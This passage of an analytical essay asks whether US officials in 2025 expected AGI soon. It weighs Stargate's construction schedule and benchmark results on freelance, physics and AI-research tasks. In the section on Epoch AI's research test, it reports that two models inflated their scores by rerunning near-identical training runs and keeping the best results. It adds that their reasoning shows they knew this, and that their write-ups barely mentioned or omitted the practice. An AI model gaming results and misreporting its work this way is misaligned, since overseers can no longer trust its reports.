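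Sacks's post makes this harder to answer. He described five major American companies that kept overtaking each other, and if no company can hold a lead for long, it isn't obvious why a country could. A country might because American companies hire each other's staff and buy the same chips, whereas China and the United States try to keep such things from each other. Small advantages can also be dangerous if they last. A country whose hackers always have tools a year newer than everyone else's could do a lot of damage without AGI.

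### Urgent language as a way to get things done

The rhetoric was useful for promoting energy production. Trump's "emergency" was about approving power plants, and Wright had wanted more energy production before he said much about AI. Wright also changed his argument to suit his listeners, talking about a second Manhattan Project at the laboratories and about cheaper electricity to people who might have to live near a data center.

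That is a good explanation of why officials chose this language, but weak evidence about whether they believed it. An official who sincerely feared losing to China would have asked for the same power plants. Albert Einstein's letter to Roosevelt also asked for government attention, and he meant what he wrote about uranium.

Officials also did not use the most urgent argument available, that AGI would arrive by 2028. Son and Altman had come close to making it for them in January 2025, and it would have justified emergency permits far better than an open-ended race did. Officials who only wanted the most alarming language would presumably have used it. A cynical explanation is also available, which is that talk of AGI makes people fear for their jobs and ask for regulation, and neither helps get data centers built.

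The language was not especially effective at raising public money. The House signaled that it would not fund the new AI office Trump had requested. Private money came more easily, and commitments for Stargate's sites have probably passed $100 billion. The companies and lenders behind those commitments were risking their own money, so they presumably expected a great deal of demand for computing, but not necessarily AGI.

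### Repeating what companies said

The officials in charge of AI policy were unusually close to technology investors, and were hearing about AI from people who had invested in it. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) calls the plan's launch "a surreal fusion of podcast and policy". Sacks co-hosts the *All-In* podcast, and venture capitalists with podcasts had been among Trump's early supporters in Silicon Valley.

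Trump's remarks at the Stargate announcement, such as that AI "seems to be very hot", sound as if he was relying on others. Members of his administration compared AI variously to the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, an arms race and the railroads, which suggests that they had never agreed on what they expected from it.

However, if officials were merely repeating the companies, they should have repeated the claims about AGI, which were the most memorable. Instead, they talked about electricity. Altman complained that power plants and data centers had become too hard to build in the United States, and Trump and Wright said much the same. But Wright came from the energy industry and could have reached that view without OpenAI. Darío Gil, the head of the Genesis Mission, had run IBM's research division and could judge AI for himself. The idea that officials were repeating the companies fits Trump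 well, since he said very little about what AI would be able to do, but it fits Wright and Gil, who ran his energy and science policy, rather badly.

### What the construction dates suggest

Five of Stargate's seven US sites are due to be finished in the last quarter of 2028. If the companies had been certain in 2025 that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027, they would have known that a building opening a year later couldn't help create it. They would have had good reason to spend their money on anything that could run sooner, such as renting existing computers or concentrating workers and equipment on a few sites. At Abilene, the first building was running about 16 months after crews began clearing the land.

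The schedule they chose makes equal sense whether they expected AGI around 2029 or later, or expected many more paying customers for chatbots and coding agents even if AGI never came.

Still, somebody who expected AGI in 2027 could have approved the same schedule. Large campuses open one building at a time, so part of the site in Shackelford County, Texas, could be running by spring 2027. Shortages of electrical equipment limit how fast anyone can build. AGI would also need computing power after it arrived, because every copy needs it to run, and while one copy of a machine that can do an engineer's job wouldn't change the economy much, a million might. For an investor who thought this way, data centers that open in 2028 would be worth more if AGI came in 2027.

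Some made-up numbers show how far the dates should move an observer's opinion. Say the observer starts with a 30 percent chance that the companies expected AGI by 2027. She thinks that companies with this expectation would choose a schedule like Stargate's half of the time, and that other companies would choose it 90 percent of the time. Her estimate should then fall to

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.19,

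or about 19 percent. She could reasonably pick other numbers, but as long as she thinks the schedule is somewhat less likely from people who expected AGI by 2027, her estimate falls without reaching zero.

For officials, the evidence is weaker still. They didn't set Stargate's dates, and at most they supported a plan whose dates fit several beliefs about AI's capabilities. Their own dates are later. Wright expected small reactors to begin supplying the grid in about 2030 or 2031, and the new Ohio campus, on land partly leased from the Energy Department, will be under construction until 2032.

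### What AI could do in January 2025

The best baseline comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For o1, a leading OpenAI model when Trump announced Stargate, that length was about 40 minutes, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). It had been 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022.

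An assistant that fails half of its 40-minute tasks is a long way from AGI, but the trend was much more impressive. Task length had grown eightfold in one year and tenfold in the next. If it kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach about 7 hours at the end of 2025, 67 hours at the end of 2026, and 670 hours, or nearly four months of full-time work, at the end of 2027. Import AI reports about 6 hours for 2025 and 12 hours for early 2026, so this extrapolation would have been close for at least the first year.

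METR's series came out two months after the White House event, so nobody there could have cited it. But OpenAI had its own tests and unreleased models, and someone who had seen them could reasonably have expected AI to improve very quickly.

Getting from there to AGI requires more assumptions. Most intellectual work isn't software, and tasks with clear instructions and a checkable result are probably easier for AI than other tasks. Employers also want workers who succeed much more than half the time.

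### Freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) was a broader test. It collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them bought from workers on Upwork. Two of the researchers, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, also wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. The projects include architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours.

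An AI agent gets the client's written brief and the files the freelancer had, and must produce the finished work, such as a set of drawings or a playable game. Trained evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. In October 2025 the best agent had a rate of 2.5 percent, equivalent to six of 240 projects.

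| Results published | Best agent's model or system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best of the agents first tested | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which explains that the newer models also had better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and organizes its work. Better scaffolding therefore probably accounts for some of the rise from 2.5 percent. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, compared with about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

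This is very fast progress for 13 months, even if scaffolding explains part of it. But the best model matched professionals on only 41 percent of the projects. That doesn't meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers most economically valuable work. The test was also easier in one way than the full range of work, because the researchers left out physical jobs and projects that require talking to a client.

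On the other hand, this standard compares Fable 5.2 with a specialist in each kind of work. Hardly any human could design a building, animate a film and program a game to a professional level, so Fable 5.2 can already do a wider range of these jobs than any one person. Whether that counts as AGI depends on whether "about as well as people" means one person or the best person for each job. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ethan Mollick, who in January 2025 had asked believers in AGI to describe daily life after it arrived, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is very good at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others.

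AI models are similarly uneven at ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Of the two leading models, Fable 5.2 came closer, scoring 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are about equal on Epoch's overall capabilities index.

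### Physics calculations

AI does far better when a problem has a definite answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Neither score means the model is AGI.

A physics test is more relevant to the Genesis Mission. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished research problems with answers that are easy to check and almost impossible to guess. A world expert could solve a typical one in a day or less. One problem requires finding an earlier paper about a type of black hole in five dimensions, reworking its equations for four, and writing a program to solve them. It took one of the paper's own authors about a day.

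With web access and no human hints, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of $2.33. Without the web it got 46, which suggests it has memorized much of the physics literature. The researchers first thought it had made several more mistakes, but in each case the expert's solution was wrong.

Two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21 problems with web access, far fewer than GPT-6 Astra. Each had only one attempt, and neither was necessarily China's best. Still, an American official looking at this test would have little reason to think that China was ahead, though he could still worry about the future.

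Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which the solver applies known methods to a new case. Physicists first have to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into a calculation. In the researchers' experience, current agents are poor at choosing problems and don't easily switch to a more promising question when they get stuck. Agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by themselves, though they had made some in mathematics, including a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

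The order creating the Genesis Mission looks fairly realistic beside these results. Gil called AI a tool that scientists should use to ask better questions, which is close to what Chandra and colleagues recommend. The science adviser Michael Kratsios promised to cut discovery times "from years to days or even hours". That now seems true of some calculations, but it is not yet true of a whole discovery in physics, where the calculation is only one of the later steps.

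### AI research

Aschenbrenner's forecast depended on AI that could do AI research by 2027, and Altman expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to measure how close AI is to automating this research.

Epoch picked a training method recently invented by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then found two strong models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, that had never seen the paper describing the method. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours on AI chips, without internet access, and told it to invent a training method that would beat a good existing one. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next. Epoch compared the improvement they achieved with that from the researchers' method.

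GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much its own method slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Scores vary by chance, so if they typically vary by one point, the best of ten identical runs will look about one and a half points better than the average run, even when the new method does nothing. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them.

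Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training and still didn't match its result, so they had trouble both inventing an idea and carrying it out. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and argues that tests with easily checked answers miss much of what researchers do.

One invention is a small sample, and the average human researcher might not have matched it in 3,000 chip-hours either. Owen and Bye say that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast and recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. Aschenbrenner's 2027 threshold looks hard to meet. Altman's 2028 date is harder to dismiss, because the freelance results changed so much in one year.

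### Correct forecasts and good reasons

The MAUD Committee's forecast of the atomic bomb was about two years too early, even though the committee had good reasons for it, including an estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need. Forecasters can also be right by luck. Son gave no evidence when he made his AGI forecast in January 2025, so the forecast was poorly supported even if AGI does arrive in 2027.

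His forecast in Tokyo two weeks later is easier to judge. He expected AGI much sooner than two years from then, and those two years end in about two months. The forecast has almost certainly failed by his 2023 definition of AGI, which was AI ten times more intelligent than all of humanity, but it was nearly right by a definition as loose as "jagged AGI".

Altman had better grounds. He ran the company that built o1, had access to models the public hadn't seen, and gave a period that ends in January 2029. But he was also raising money, and outsiders couldn't check his evidence, so doubting him was reasonable at the time, though it is less so now. The survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers doesn't settle the matter, because the 10 percent chance they gave for 2027 was for machines that outperform humans at every possible task without help, a harder standard than his.

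Wright's prediction that AI would change the world in "the next several years" has held up well, though it was vague enough that a much slower technology might also have fulfilled it. He gave reasons for wanting to win, such as China's resources, but hardly any for expecting AI to improve so fast.

What AI could do in 2026 also doesn't show what officials believed in 2025. METR's trend suggests that progress was partly predictable, so a well-informed official was more likely to have expected it. But officials had to know about the trend to learn from it, and those who talked about AI in public cited power shortages and China far more often than tests of AI models.

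The Trump administration has not made public any assessment of when AGI might arrive like the ones Vannevar Bush had for the atomic bomb.
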